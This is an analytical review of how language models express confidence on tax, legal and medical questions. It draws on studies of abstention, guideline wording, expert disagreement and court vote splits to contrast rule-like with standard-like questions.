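The level matters most if the taxpayer loses. Under the regulation reproduced by Tax Notes, an item does not count toward the penalty for substantially understating tax if the taxpayer had substantial authority for it or adequately disclosed it. Someone with a 40% chance of winning can therefore claim a deduction, lose in court, and owe the tax and interest but not that penalty. A reasonable basis generally protects against the separate penalty for negligence, but a taxpayer with only a reasonable basis would also have to disclose the position to avoid the understatement penalty.

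The test for tax shelters is stricter because the taxpayer needs substantial authority and must also reasonably believe that the position is more likely than not to succeed. The adviser's stated confidence can be part of the defense because a taxpayer can show this belief, according to *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers*, by relying in good faith on an adviser's opinion that analyzes the facts and authorities and states its conclusion unambiguously.

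The scale rates each position separately, so both sides of a dispute can have substantial authority, as when the taxpayer has a 40% chance of winning and the IRS has 60%. An assistant that gave only the more likely answer, such as that a money-losing farm is a hobby, would leave out that the taxpayer could still claim the losses without an understatement penalty.

The scale also defines the probability as the chance that the position would succeed if someone challenged it. Wood LLP notes that the adviser has to assume an audit. Without that assumption, almost any position would look safe. In *Exceptional Cases*, the tax law professor Emily Cauble (2025) reports that for the 2017 tax year the IRS audited only 0.3% of returns that did not claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers. An assistant that predicted what would happen to the taxpayer could be more than 99%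 sure that a deduction would cause no trouble, even if a court would very probably refuse it.

Finally, the scale assumes that the adviser has done the research, so a low rating indicates doubt about the law or how it applies. A model's low confidence may only reflect poor recall.

### Models that calculate tax

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested what models do when the facts of a tax question do not determine the answer. They used 91 short cases from SARA, a collection of questions about US federal income tax. For each case, they gave the models the relevant statute and asked for the tax due as a single number, or "null" if the facts did not settle it.

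In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, married Bob that February and filed separately from him. GPT-5 mini gave the correct tax, $6,621. When the researchers removed her income from the description, the model abstained. When they restored the income and added a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, which contradicted the rest of the description, the model answered $6,621 again.

Sadowski and Chudziak made 78 versions with a missing number and 108 with contradictory facts about marriage, filing status or dependents. In a separate call, they gave each model the same material and asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The table gives averages over three runs for the four models that did well on the original cases.

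| Model | Original cases right, within 10% | Abstained, number missing | Abstained, facts contradictory | Found the contradiction when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0% | 83.0% |

The models could usually detect the contradictions, but they still gave the original answer in 63–76% of the contradictory cases. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest a possible reason, which they did not test: a missing income leaves a gap in the calculation, but a model given two conflicting filing statuses can pick one and continue.

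(Two other models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were right on only 29.7% and 17.9% of the original cases. They answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the required format left them little room to work through the arithmetic.)

The study measured abstention and accuracy, not stated confidence. It tested only rule-like questions, so it provides no comparison with standard-like ones. Still, an exact figure like $6,621 looks certain to a user, and in the contradictory cases that impression was wrong. Asking Alice how she filed would have been better.

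Asking a model the same question three times and treating any disagreement between its answers as a warning caught only 11–35% of the contradictions, far fewer than the direct check. Most of the models ran with reduced randomness, so more varied sampling might have caught more. Still, the result adds to the evidence that checking whether a model's answers agree is a poor substitute for asking it about uncertainty in its answer.

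The check also flagged a missing fact 80% of the time on the original cases, which have correct answers. These warnings were defensible, because the descriptions often omit details that a strict reader could require, such as whether the taxpayer is blind. But an assistant that passed them all on would cast doubt on most calculations, and users would soon ignore the warnings. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore made the system abstain only when the check found a contradiction. This raised abstention on the contradictory cases to 77–83% for the four models in the table and lowered their accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

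The models were worst at flagging descriptions that mentioned a child but also said the taxpayer had no dependents. They caught 30–59% of these conflicts, compared with 95–97% of those between joint and separate filing. A child counts as a dependent only if it meets tests such as those for age and support, so whether two statements conflict can itself be a legal question, and some of the apparent misses may be correct.

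The accuracy figures also depend on a generous 10% margin. At a 1% margin, which better suits a question with an exact answer, GPT-5 mini's accuracy was 87.9%. A model that claimed 97% confidence in the exact tax due would have been overconfident, even though the accuracy at the 10% margin seems to support that claim.

Scores are much lower on a German benchmark. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) collected 115 questions from university tax law exams. They split each reference solution into legal statements, each worth a set number of points, and had another language model grade the answers with partial credit. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, earned 39% of the points. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on German tax law earned 28%, and GPT-4o-mini earned 22%. These models are well behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what an assistant can do now.

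Wind and colleagues describe German tax law as highly codified, with many cross-references and detailed numerical rules, so the questions on which the models scored poorly were governed largely by rules. But the main results cover only accuracy, and the exams mix calculation, recall and legal argument. Their grading method would suit a study of confidence, because a researcher could label each statement in the reference solution as rule-like or standard-like, then ask a model how sure it was of the corresponding part of its answer.

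### The Interactive Tax Assistant

The IRS has offered the public an online tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, since 2010. It uses a decision tree rather than a language model. It asks a fixed series of questions, and the user's replies lead to an answer that the agency wrote in advance. Blank and Osofsky examined it in *Automated Agencies* as part of a study of automated guidance across the US government. IRS officials told them that the tool received over five million visits in 2020, about twice as many as in a normal year.

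The tool was often accurate on simple matters such as filing deadlines. On slightly more complex questions, Blank and Osofsky found that it often presented contested law as settled or left out exceptions. They call this "simplexity", meaning that the government explains complex or ambiguous law as if it were simple, without changing the law itself. The errors would have led some users to pay too little tax and others too much.

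One of their examples is a car salesperson who wants a Master of Business Administration (MBA) degree to move into management at his dealership. He asks the tool whether he can deduct the cost. One of its questions is whether the degree is necessary to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or employer. He says no, since managers at the dealership don't officially need one. After a few more questions, the tool's answer is that the expenses are deductible.

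Courts have decided such cases both ways, and Blank and Osofsky cite two wins for taxpayers and two for the IRS. The tool didn't ask in detail why he wanted the degree, and its yes-or-no questions didn't let him explain his particular circumstances. It therefore left out the judgment a court would have to make, and answered as firmly as it would have about a filing deadline.

The tool also passes some legal judgments to the user. In another version of the example, which Cauble takes from a later book by Blank and Osofsky, a recent graduate has just started a job and is considering an MBA. The tool asks whether the expenses relate to a business or employment "already established" when the studies began. The case law does not clearly support a "yes", although that answer seems obvious and the question looks like a simple one of fact. A user who clicks "yes" makes a legal judgment without knowing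 it, and the tool then treats that judgment as certain.

If the tool's answer depends on three replies of this kind, and each independently has an 80% chance of being legally correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8³, or about 51%, but the answer doesn't indicate this.

In the graduate's case, however, a rule decides the answer. The tool's reply first indicates that the expenses are deductible, then adds that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses under the 2017 tax law. Cauble points out that the graduate is an employee, so this last point overrides the rest of the reply. The court decisions that Blank and Osofsky cite for the car salesperson date from 1977 to 2005, before that law, so he presumably couldn't deduct his expenses now either. The disputed judgment still matters for self-employed people.

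An assistant that told the graduate that courts have ruled both ways would therefore be underconfident. It would have correctly recognized a standard but missed the rule that makes the standard irrelevant. Before expressing doubt about a standard, an assistant should check whether a fixed condition already decides the case.

### The case for simple answers

Agencies have good reasons to keep their answers short. A federal statute requires them to write clearly and concisely, and officials told Blank and Osofsky that many people are unable or unwilling to read complex material. Budgets are also tight, and automated tools answer faster than staff. The IRS built the forerunner of this one because its telephone staff were giving inconsistent answers. The agency tries to choose topics that do not need lengthy legal analysis, although Cauble thinks it has gone well beyond such topics.

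A wrong answer can be costly for the person who follows it. The tool's answers do not bind the IRS, and they are not on the official list of sources that a taxpayer must rely on to show a reasonable basis. Blank and Osofsky (2022) conclude that people who rely on the agency's informal guidance have almost no protection against penalties. Cauble is slightly more optimistic, because reliance on the guidance may count as one factor in showing that a taxpayer acted reasonably and in good faith.

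Whether an answer should mention exceptions depends partly on what readers do with them. Cauble (2026) surveyed 2,191 US adults for *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance*. Each read about one of four tax problems and saw one kind of guidance: an extract from an IRS publication, the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions and answer, or an invented phone call based on that tool.

In one problem, Alice wins a refrigerator in a raffle and has it sent to a friend. She owes tax on its value. The publication says that prizes are taxable, but also that people who refuse a prize should leave its value out of their income. Of those who read it, 43% wrongly concluded that Alice did not have to include the refrigerator. The tool put "The prize or award is taxable" at the top and mentioned refusals further down, and 29% of those who saw its answer made the same mistake. Playing down the exception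 helped because it did not apply to Alice. In problems where the missing detail decided the outcome, people who saw the tool's answer were more likely to be misled.

In another problem, the law itself is unclear. Alice has breathing difficulties, and on her doctor's advice she leaves a city filled with wildfire smoke. She sees no doctor while she is away, and wonders whether she can deduct the trip as a medical expense. Courts have looked closely at the facts of such trips. They allowed the deduction for a couple whose doctors had prescribed the Florida sun for specific conditions. They refused it to a man whose wife had traveled on her cardiologist's advice, partly because the couple had taken similar trips as vacations. The IRS publication reduces this to something like a rule: the trip must be essential to "receiving medical services".

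Cauble asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each average below covers only the people who gave the answer in that row.

| Answer | IRS publication | Interactive Tax Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is not taxable (wrong) | 43%, confidence 3.72 | 29%, confidence 3.77 |
| The trip is not deductible (uncertain) | 77%, confidence 4.04 | 53%, confidence 3.49 |

People who read the publication were more confident about the unsettled trip than about the prize, where the law is clear. Cauble did not test this difference, and the two problems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that firm wording can make people confident about a standard-like question. On the trip, people who saw the tool's answer were significantly less confident. Cauble tentatively attributes this to the tool asking whether the trip was for "qualified medical care", which people were unsure they had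 answered correctly.

People's confidence also gave little indication of whether they were right. Across the twelve groups, 53–75% of people whose answers were mistaken or possibly mistaken were very or extremely confident, compared with 53–76% of those who were probably correct. The survey measured readers' confidence, not a system's, but its results imply that an assistant cannot rely on users to notice when an answer is doubtful.

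Cauble recommends that the tool find out whether an exception could apply to the user before deciding whether to mention it. For the refrigerator, it could ask whether Alice refused the prize or told the organizers to send it to someone else. These should be simple questions of fact, since users can misread more complicated ones. The tool's question about trips for general health included the words "even if the trip is made on the advice of a doctor". This was meant to warn users that a doctor's advice is not enough, but some thought it meant that a doctor's advice was required. More questions would take longer to answer, though Cauble thinks many users would accept that.

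Tests that depend on all the circumstances may have too many possible exceptions for a decision tree. For these, Cauble suggests directing users to a discussion of the topic, which may be less likely than a definite answer to make them overconfident. She contrasts the tool with an IRS letter ruling, for which a taxpayer pays a fee and has to disclose every relevant fact. Officials can then notice something unusual that no fixed list of questions would have covered.

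A language model could let users describe their situation in the same way, and then ask for any missing details. But its answers would be harder to control. Cauble notes that the IRS can work out in advance every answer its current tool could give, but couldn't do this with generative AI. Agencies have so far avoided using such systems for guidance because their answers are more likely to depart from the law.

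## Medical guidelines and clinical judgment

Doctors also work with both fixed criteria and judgment. Suppose a guideline says they should offer a drug to anyone whose blood pressure stays at 140 or above, and consider it for people between 130 and 139 in light of their other risks and how they feel about taking a daily pill. Real guidelines contain many recommendations like these. Whether the first recommendation covers a patient with a steady reading of 150 is a rule-like question. Whether a patient at 135 should take the drug is a standard-like question, because answering it requires weighing her risks and preferences.

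### What outcomes can settle

The analogy with law fails in one important respect because patients' outcomes can test medical advice. A trial can show that a drug does not work, but no later event could show in the same way that the Tax Court was wrong about the horse breeders. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used a catalog of 395 once-standard practices that randomized trials later overturned. Nearly all of them had seemed to have strong support before the trials.

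An assistant that was 99% confident that most doctors recommended one of these practices would have been right about that, but the assistant would still have been wrong to reassure the patient. Hart held that a borderline case has no correct answer until a court decides it. His view doesn't fit this kind of question, because a drug either prevents strokes or doesn't, even while experts disagree.

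Trials could show that the blood pressure drug prevents one stroke for every hundred people who take it for five years, but not whether that benefit is worth a daily pill and some dizziness. Two patients who understood the evidence could reasonably choose differently. One patient's outcome is also a poor test of the advice, since a person can have a stroke despite the right treatment.

### Strength and certainty in GRADE

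Many guideline panels use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the evidence separately from the recommendation. The panel rates its certainty about a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low, and its recommendation as strong or weak (also called "conditional"). A strong recommendation is meant for nearly all patients in the situation. A weak one leaves more room for individual decisions, because the evidence is limited or patients' values differ.

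The two ratings often go together, but not always. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) covers all 59 statements from four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps. The counts below are derived from the paper's totals.

| | High- or moderate-quality evidence | Low-quality evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | 34 | 10 |
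| Weak recommendation | 7 | 8 |

The ten strong recommendations that rest on low-quality evidence may still be reasonable. Suppose a patient will die within days without treatment, and the only evidence for a cheap drug with mild side effects is a handful of case reports. A panel might think the drug has a 20% chance of working and still recommend it strongly, because almost anyone would accept a day of nausea for a 20% chance of survival. Conversely, if excellent trials showed that a drug adds a month of life but makes most people ill, the panel would recommend it weakly because patients would disagree about whether to take it.

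A single confidence figure would therefore be ambiguous in medicine even if all experts agreed. The dying patient should hear both that taking the drug is almost certainly the right decision and that the drug probably won't work.

GRADE's strong and weak categories don't correspond exactly to rule-like and standard-like questions. The question of what a guideline recommends is rule-like in both categories, because anyone can look up the answer. The question of whether a particular patient should follow a weak recommendation is usually standard-like. A weak recommendation can also contain an exact number. Results reported separately for strong and weak recommendations are therefore only indirect evidence about the two kinds of question, but they are the most direct evidence that guideline studies provide.

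### Firm wording for weak recommendations

Maida and colleagues wrote a short patient case for each of the 59 statements and asked GPT-5.2 for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists judged whether each response matched the guideline's content and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. A response failed the second test if, for example, it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation.

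| Statements | Content matched | Wording suited |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation (44) | 91% | 86% |
| Weak recommendation (15) | 93% | 33% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence (41) | 93% | 90% |
| Low-quality evidence (18) | 89% | 44% |

GPT-5.2 was as accurate on the content of weak recommendations as on that of strong ones, but it usually worded the weak ones too firmly. A model that wrote "should" every time would score 100% on strong recommendations and 0% on weak ones, and GPT-5.2's results tend toward that pattern. This is fairly direct evidence that, with an ordinary prompt, a model's wording varies less than it should.

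Maida and colleagues call their second measure "calibration", but they use the word in a different sense from Section 1. According to *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a grader can judge whether the uncertainty in one response suits the case, but assessing probabilistic calibration requires predictions and outcomes from many cases.

The study is also small, with only 15 weak recommendations and one response to each prompt. The specialists knew each recommendation's strength when they graded the wording. The wording suited seven or eight of the ten strong recommendations with low-quality evidence; the exact number is unclear because the published subgroup counts disagree by one response. The best response in those cases would be firm about what to do and tentative about whether it will work, but a single yes-or-no score can't show whether GPT-5.2 made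 that distinction.

A second prompt told GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to adjust its wording accordingly. The number of responses with suitable wording rose from 44 to 56 of the 59. The prompt did not state how strong each recommendation was, so the model must have recalled this or worked it out. Only three responses failed, so at least 41 of the 44 strong recommendations still had suitable wording, which shows that the model did not simply hedge everything.

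Newer models also did well when researchers asked them directly about the strength of recommendations. In *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2026) turned 38 recommendations about a laser operation for short-sightedness into questions. GPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V4 each graded the strength of every recommendation three times, on a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.88 for agreement with the guideline and DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.74, where 1 means identical grades. Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model disagreed with the guideline, it endorsed the recommendation less strongly.

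One of these recommendations, graded +1 in the guideline, was that the operation can correct astigmatism from −0.25 to −5.00 diopters. DeepSeek-V4 graded it 0 on the grounds that the lower limit was unsettled. Whether a patient's eyes fall within the range is as rule-like a question as whether a driver exceeded the speed limit, but experts can still doubt whether the range is set correctly. Lu and colleagues did not report agreement separately for strong and weak recommendations.

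Smaller models did much worse in Tayebi Arasteh's study. He asked 22 openly available models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale, and their stated grades were no better than chance. A simple program that read the models' internal activity did better, with a median score of 72% for telling the grades apart, where chance is 50%. But it seems to have relied mostly on the words in the claim, and what it learned did not carry over to new topics or grading systems.

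The task may have been unfair to the models. About 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, and Tayebi Arasteh graded each of these by comparing the trial's risk of bias with that of the other trials in the collection. Even an expert would struggle to guess that grade from the finding alone.

### When the answer key counts doubt as an error

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, found that models hesitated more on weak recommendations. They used 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association. Class 1 recommendations are strong, 2a moderate and 2b weak, while class 3 means the care has no benefit or causes harm. A separate letter grades the evidence from A, the best, to C. For example, one recommendation is that a certain heart scan "is reasonable" for some patients with chest pain. In a legal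 standard, "reasonable" would leave the reader to judge what is acceptable, but here it marks a class 2a recommendation, and the evidence for this one is level A.

GPT-4o-mini classified whether the evidence supported each recommendation as "yes", "no" or "unknown", and was right 94% of the time. Of its 158 errors, 115 were on class 2b recommendations and only three were on recommendations with level A evidence. These are counts rather than rates, and class 2b may have more errors simply because it contains more recommendations. In 132 of the errors, the output was "unknown" where the answer key had "yes".

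"Unknown" is a defensible answer when the guideline labels a recommendation weak, but the scoring counted it as a mistake. The model also rated the evidence on a five-point scale. Its average ratings fell as they should, but only slightly, from about 4.1 for level A to between 3.6 and 3.8 for level C. These ratings describe the evidence, not the model's confidence in its own answer.

The contrast with GPT-5.2's firm wording probably comes more from the questions than from the models. In their first prompt, Maida and colleagues asked what to do, while Wang and Chen asked about the evidence and offered "unknown" as an answer. Ordinary users are more likely to ask what to do.

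In Wang and Chen's other tests, models answered "no evidence" too rarely in some cases and too often in others. On questions from systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a topic, GPT-5 recognized only 37% of the cases where the answer was "no evidence". On questions from guidelines written as ordinary prose, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "no evidence" to about a third of the 8,690 questions whose answer was "yes", so calling that model simply overconfident would be misleading.

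Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations and recorded the strength and evidence level of each, so a much larger comparison of strong and weak recommendations should be possible. The eight models they tested followed between 22% and 63% of the recommendations in simulated conversations. The paper breaks these results down by region and medical specialty, and it measures adherence rather than confidence. None of the guideline studies described here reports a model's stated probability of being right separately for strong and weak recommendations.

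### Questions that specialists vote on

Every two years, breast cancer specialists at the St. Gallen consensus conference vote on treatment questions where the evidence is thin or disputed. Pan, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, gave several models two treatment guidelines and 139 questions from the 2025 conference. They separated 25 questions on which at least 80% of the experts had agreed, and which the guidelines generally covered, from 114 that required more judgment. The table shows how often each model's most frequent answer matched the experts' most popular answer.

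| Model | 25 settled questions | 114 judgment questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 88% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 84% | 59% |

This is close to a comparison of rule-like and standard-like questions, although the vote itself partly defined the groups. Across all 139 questions, the most popular answer got an average of 62% of the vote. It got at least 80% on each of the settled questions, so it must have averaged 58% or less on the judgment questions. A randomly chosen panel member would therefore have matched the most popular answer on the judgment questions about as often as the models did, so the drop does not show that the models have worse judgment than doctors.

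The models' consistency is harder to defend. Pan and colleagues asked each question at least five times, and DeepSeek-V3 gave its most frequent answer in 87% of the runs on average. They did not report this figure separately for settled and judgment questions, but even if the model never varied on the settled ones, it must have averaged at least 84% on the judgment ones. If we treat that as its confidence that it had picked the panel's favorite answer, it was overconfident by about 25 percentage points. However, as with GPT-5 in the car accident case, the model may have kept choosing an answer that it rated only slightly above the others.

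*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 81 questions from the same conference. The models picked the experts' favorite answer 54–64% of the time. Agreement was below 50% where the experts were most divided and 75–100% where they were nearly unanimous.

They then looked at the 40 questions on which at most two of the four models had matched the panel. An oncologist on the team attributed the mismatch to missing knowledge or poor reasoning on 18 questions and to a defensible alternative on 14. On the other eight, he saw a good point in the models' answers. So a little under half of these disagreements were like the judges' mistake about where the two friends lived, which better information could correct. This was one reviewer's assessment, and it covers only the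 disputed half of the questions.

The prompts also asked each model for a confidence level, but the published analysis covers only agreement. Comparing those confidence levels with the size of the expert majority would directly test whether models express more doubt when experts are divided.

Models may not be able to tell when experts disagree. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, compared models with an expert consensus on what surgeons should report about spinal operations. The models ranked the items in roughly the right order, but they tended to endorse everything, so they did not reliably separate items with strong consensus from contested ones.

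### How much should new information change a judgment?

Medical educators use the script concordance test for questions on which good doctors differ. Each item presents a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The test-taker rates how the information changes the likelihood, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same item. Under the usual scoring method, the credit for a rating is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular rating.

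For example, suppose a patient is short of breath, the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, and the new information is a slightly fast heartbeat. The votes below are invented.

| Rating | Votes from ten experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| +1 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

The ten experts would average (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) ÷ 10 = 0.77 on this item, so a score well below 100% is normal even for an expert. The method gives partial credit for minority views, but a test-taker does best by choosing the most popular rating. Unlike calibration to an expert distribution, the method never rewards reporting how the experts' ratings were split.

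McCoy and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 750 such items from ten collections and published it in the journal *NEJM AI*. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists scores for five of the models.

| Model | Score |
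|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also reported scores of 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They scored much lower than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams, where each question has one right answer.

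McCoy and colleagues describe the models as strikingly overconfident, "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts" and failing to identify when new information should change nothing. On the invented item, a model that answered +2 would get no credit. Models trained to reason step by step overused the strong ratings, although the best performer, o3, is also a reasoning model.

This is overconfidence about what a piece of evidence shows; the models gave no confidence levels for their ratings. Some of it may arise because the models use +2 to mean "clearly more likely", while a doctor would reserve it for a near-certain diagnosis. Either way, a patient who asked what a test result meant would probably get an answer that overstated its significance.

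*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested newer models on 194 real emergency room cases. The models received evidence in stages and rated how each new piece affected several possible diagnoses. Two physicians independently rated the same items and gave the same score only 52.6% of the time, so a third settled their disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the final ratings and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.54 and 0.69. GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 with or without extended reasoning.

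Not all of the newer models overreacted. Mehandru and colleagues counted how often each one changed its assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 418 times without extended reasoning and 737 times with it, and GPT-5.2 did so 354 times without it and 323 times with it. These counts include both small and extreme changes, so they can't show whether the newer models still tend to give extreme ratings.

### One diagnosis or a list of possibilities

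Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, revealing the facts in stages. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. But early in the case, when asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms and that doctors should investigate), every model failed to give an appropriate list more than 80% of the time.

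The study's main score covers five parts of clinical reasoning. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes the score as the area of a polygon, so a model that is very weak in one part scores lower than its average would suggest. Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%.

These results measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the models were less confident in their lists than in their final diagnoses. The tasks also differ in more than openness, because the models had fewer facts at the start and had to find several answers instead of one. But a model that stated the same confidence at both stages would be badly miscalibrated at one of them, and the error would matter most early on, when a doctor is deciding which tests to order.

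### Choosing "I don't know"

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would decline to answer when they should. The researchers replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with another option, as Demir did with his court holdings. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, with three wrong answers remaining, GPT-5.2 chose the new option just over half the time when it was "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance".

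So in many of these cases, GPT-5.2 could reject all the wrong answers but picked one of them when the only alternative was "I don't know." A user or developer who relied on that response to detect uncertainty would miss much of it.

Guo and colleagues also offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose the first if they could confidently rule out the other answers and the second if they were too uncertain to decide. The table shows averages for all 17 models, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

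| Questions | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | "None of the Above" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (exam questions on medical knowledge) | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| MedQA (exam questions about patients) | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| JAMA Clinical Challenges (difficult real cases) | 71% | 5% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time on each of the three collections. The journal cases ask what the doctor should do next, so they probably call for the most judgment. The models were wrong most often on these cases but chose "I don't know" least often. A well-calibrated assistant would do the opposite, although the three collections also differ in length, source and difficulty.

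The study measured what the models chose, not how confident they were. A student who loses nothing for a wrong answer should always guess, even with a 30% chance of being right, and models may have learned the same habit from tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Guo and colleagues' instructions should have discouraged guessing, but a model could have ignored them and still reported 30% confidence if asked. An assistant that gave its best guess along with that figure would be more useful to a doctor than one that declined to answer.

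## What expert disagreement shows

Using expert disagreement to identify standard-like questions makes sense only if experts often disagree about how to apply standards but mostly agree about how to apply rules. Even then, a model's confidence need not match how much the experts disagree. Records of judges' votes and doctors' grades give some evidence on both points, though nobody collected them to compare rules with standards.

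### Divided votes at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether countries have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Much of the Convention is standard-like. For example, it requires courts to hear cases within a "reasonable time" and bans "degrading treatment" without defining it. The judges vote on each article at issue, and the court publishes the count. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) collected the votes from about 11,000 cases decided between 2001 and 2019, which yielded 17,604 pairs of a case and an article.

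The judges were applying standards, yet they divided on only about 7% of the pairs. A single judge dissented in about 60% of the divided votes in seven-judge chambers. If every vote had come from a chamber of seven, a model whose confidence exactly matched the vote shares would have averaged about 98% confidence in the court's decisions.

The 7% describes one court's cases, not standards in general. The judges deliberate before they vote, so a 7–0 result is not seven independent opinions. Cases covered by well-established case law go to three-judge committees, and precedent may have turned many of those questions into something like rules, as in Korobkin's example of the unheated apartment. On the other hand, applicants normally must first go through their own country's courts, so some easy disputes never reach Strasbourg. The collection also has no matching set of rule-like questions.

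Xu and colleagues then tested which factors were associated with more evenly divided votes. They measured how divided each vote was using entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for a 6–1 vote and 0.68 for a 4–3 vote.

| Feature of the case | Average entropy without it | Average entropy with it |
|---|---|---|
| The court later named it a "key case" | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| The country sued has a strong democratic reputation | 0.48 | 0.51 |
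| The applicant counts as vulnerable | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The 17-judge Grand Chamber decided it | 0.50 | 0.49 |

These averages must cover only divided votes, because including unanimous ones would lower them to about 0.03. They therefore measure how evenly the judges split when they disagreed, but not why they disagreed.

Xu and colleagues used the "key case" label as a proxy for normative uncertainty, where a court could justify its decision through more than one reading of the law. Key cases often raise new and complex issues, so they expected more division among judges in these cases, but found slightly less. Legal experts suggested that the court, which picks key cases after deciding them, may prefer those on which the judges agreed, to keep its case law coherent. If so, the label is a poor test of whether open questions divide judges.

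The result for vulnerable applicants fits the assumption better. The Convention does not define vulnerability, and the judges don't explain how they identify it, so deciding who is vulnerable is itself a standard-like question. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the reported t-value of 1.89 would normally give a p of about 0.06. The result also covers only cases under the article on torture and degrading treatment.

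The difference between countries is statistically clearer but very small, and it may reflect politics more than the wording of the law. Xu and colleagues also cite research showing that when the court finds a violation, the judge from the country being sued dissents more often than other judges, so a lone dissent from that judge is weak evidence that the legal question was open.

### Model confidence on disputed questions

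Xu and colleagues trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict from the facts of a case whether the court would find a violation. They compared its probabilities with the court's decisions and the judges' votes.

| | Unanimous votes (1,463 pairs) | Divided votes (112 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | 69 | 54 |
| ECE | 23% | 30% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 3% | 8% |
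| Average distance from the judges' votes | 25 points | 41 points |
| Distance after temperature scaling | 37 points | 28 points |

LegalBERT was less accurate and worse calibrated when the judges were divided. Among the divided cases, however, a case's difficulty for the model was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had split (correlation −0.07). Training the model on vote shares instead of the majority decision barely brought its predictions closer to the votes.

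Temperature scaling made the model's confidence a much better guide to its own accuracy, but on the unanimous cases it also moved that confidence further from the judges' votes. After scaling, the model gave an average probability of 63% to outcomes that every judge had supported. This was reasonable because the model often predicted the wrong outcome. Had its confidence matched the judges' near-certainty without its predictions improving, it would have been confidently wrong in many cases. The judges' split is a good target for forecasting their votes, but the model's confidence in its own answer also has to account for its mistakes.

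LegalBERT is far behind current assistants, and Xu and colleagues did not test any large language models. But newer models may not be better at predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 experimental setups on three tasks. Training models to reason by rewarding answers that a program can verify made them worse at predicting how human annotators would split, while asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step helped. It is uncertain whether these results apply to court votes, because the annotators were not judges.

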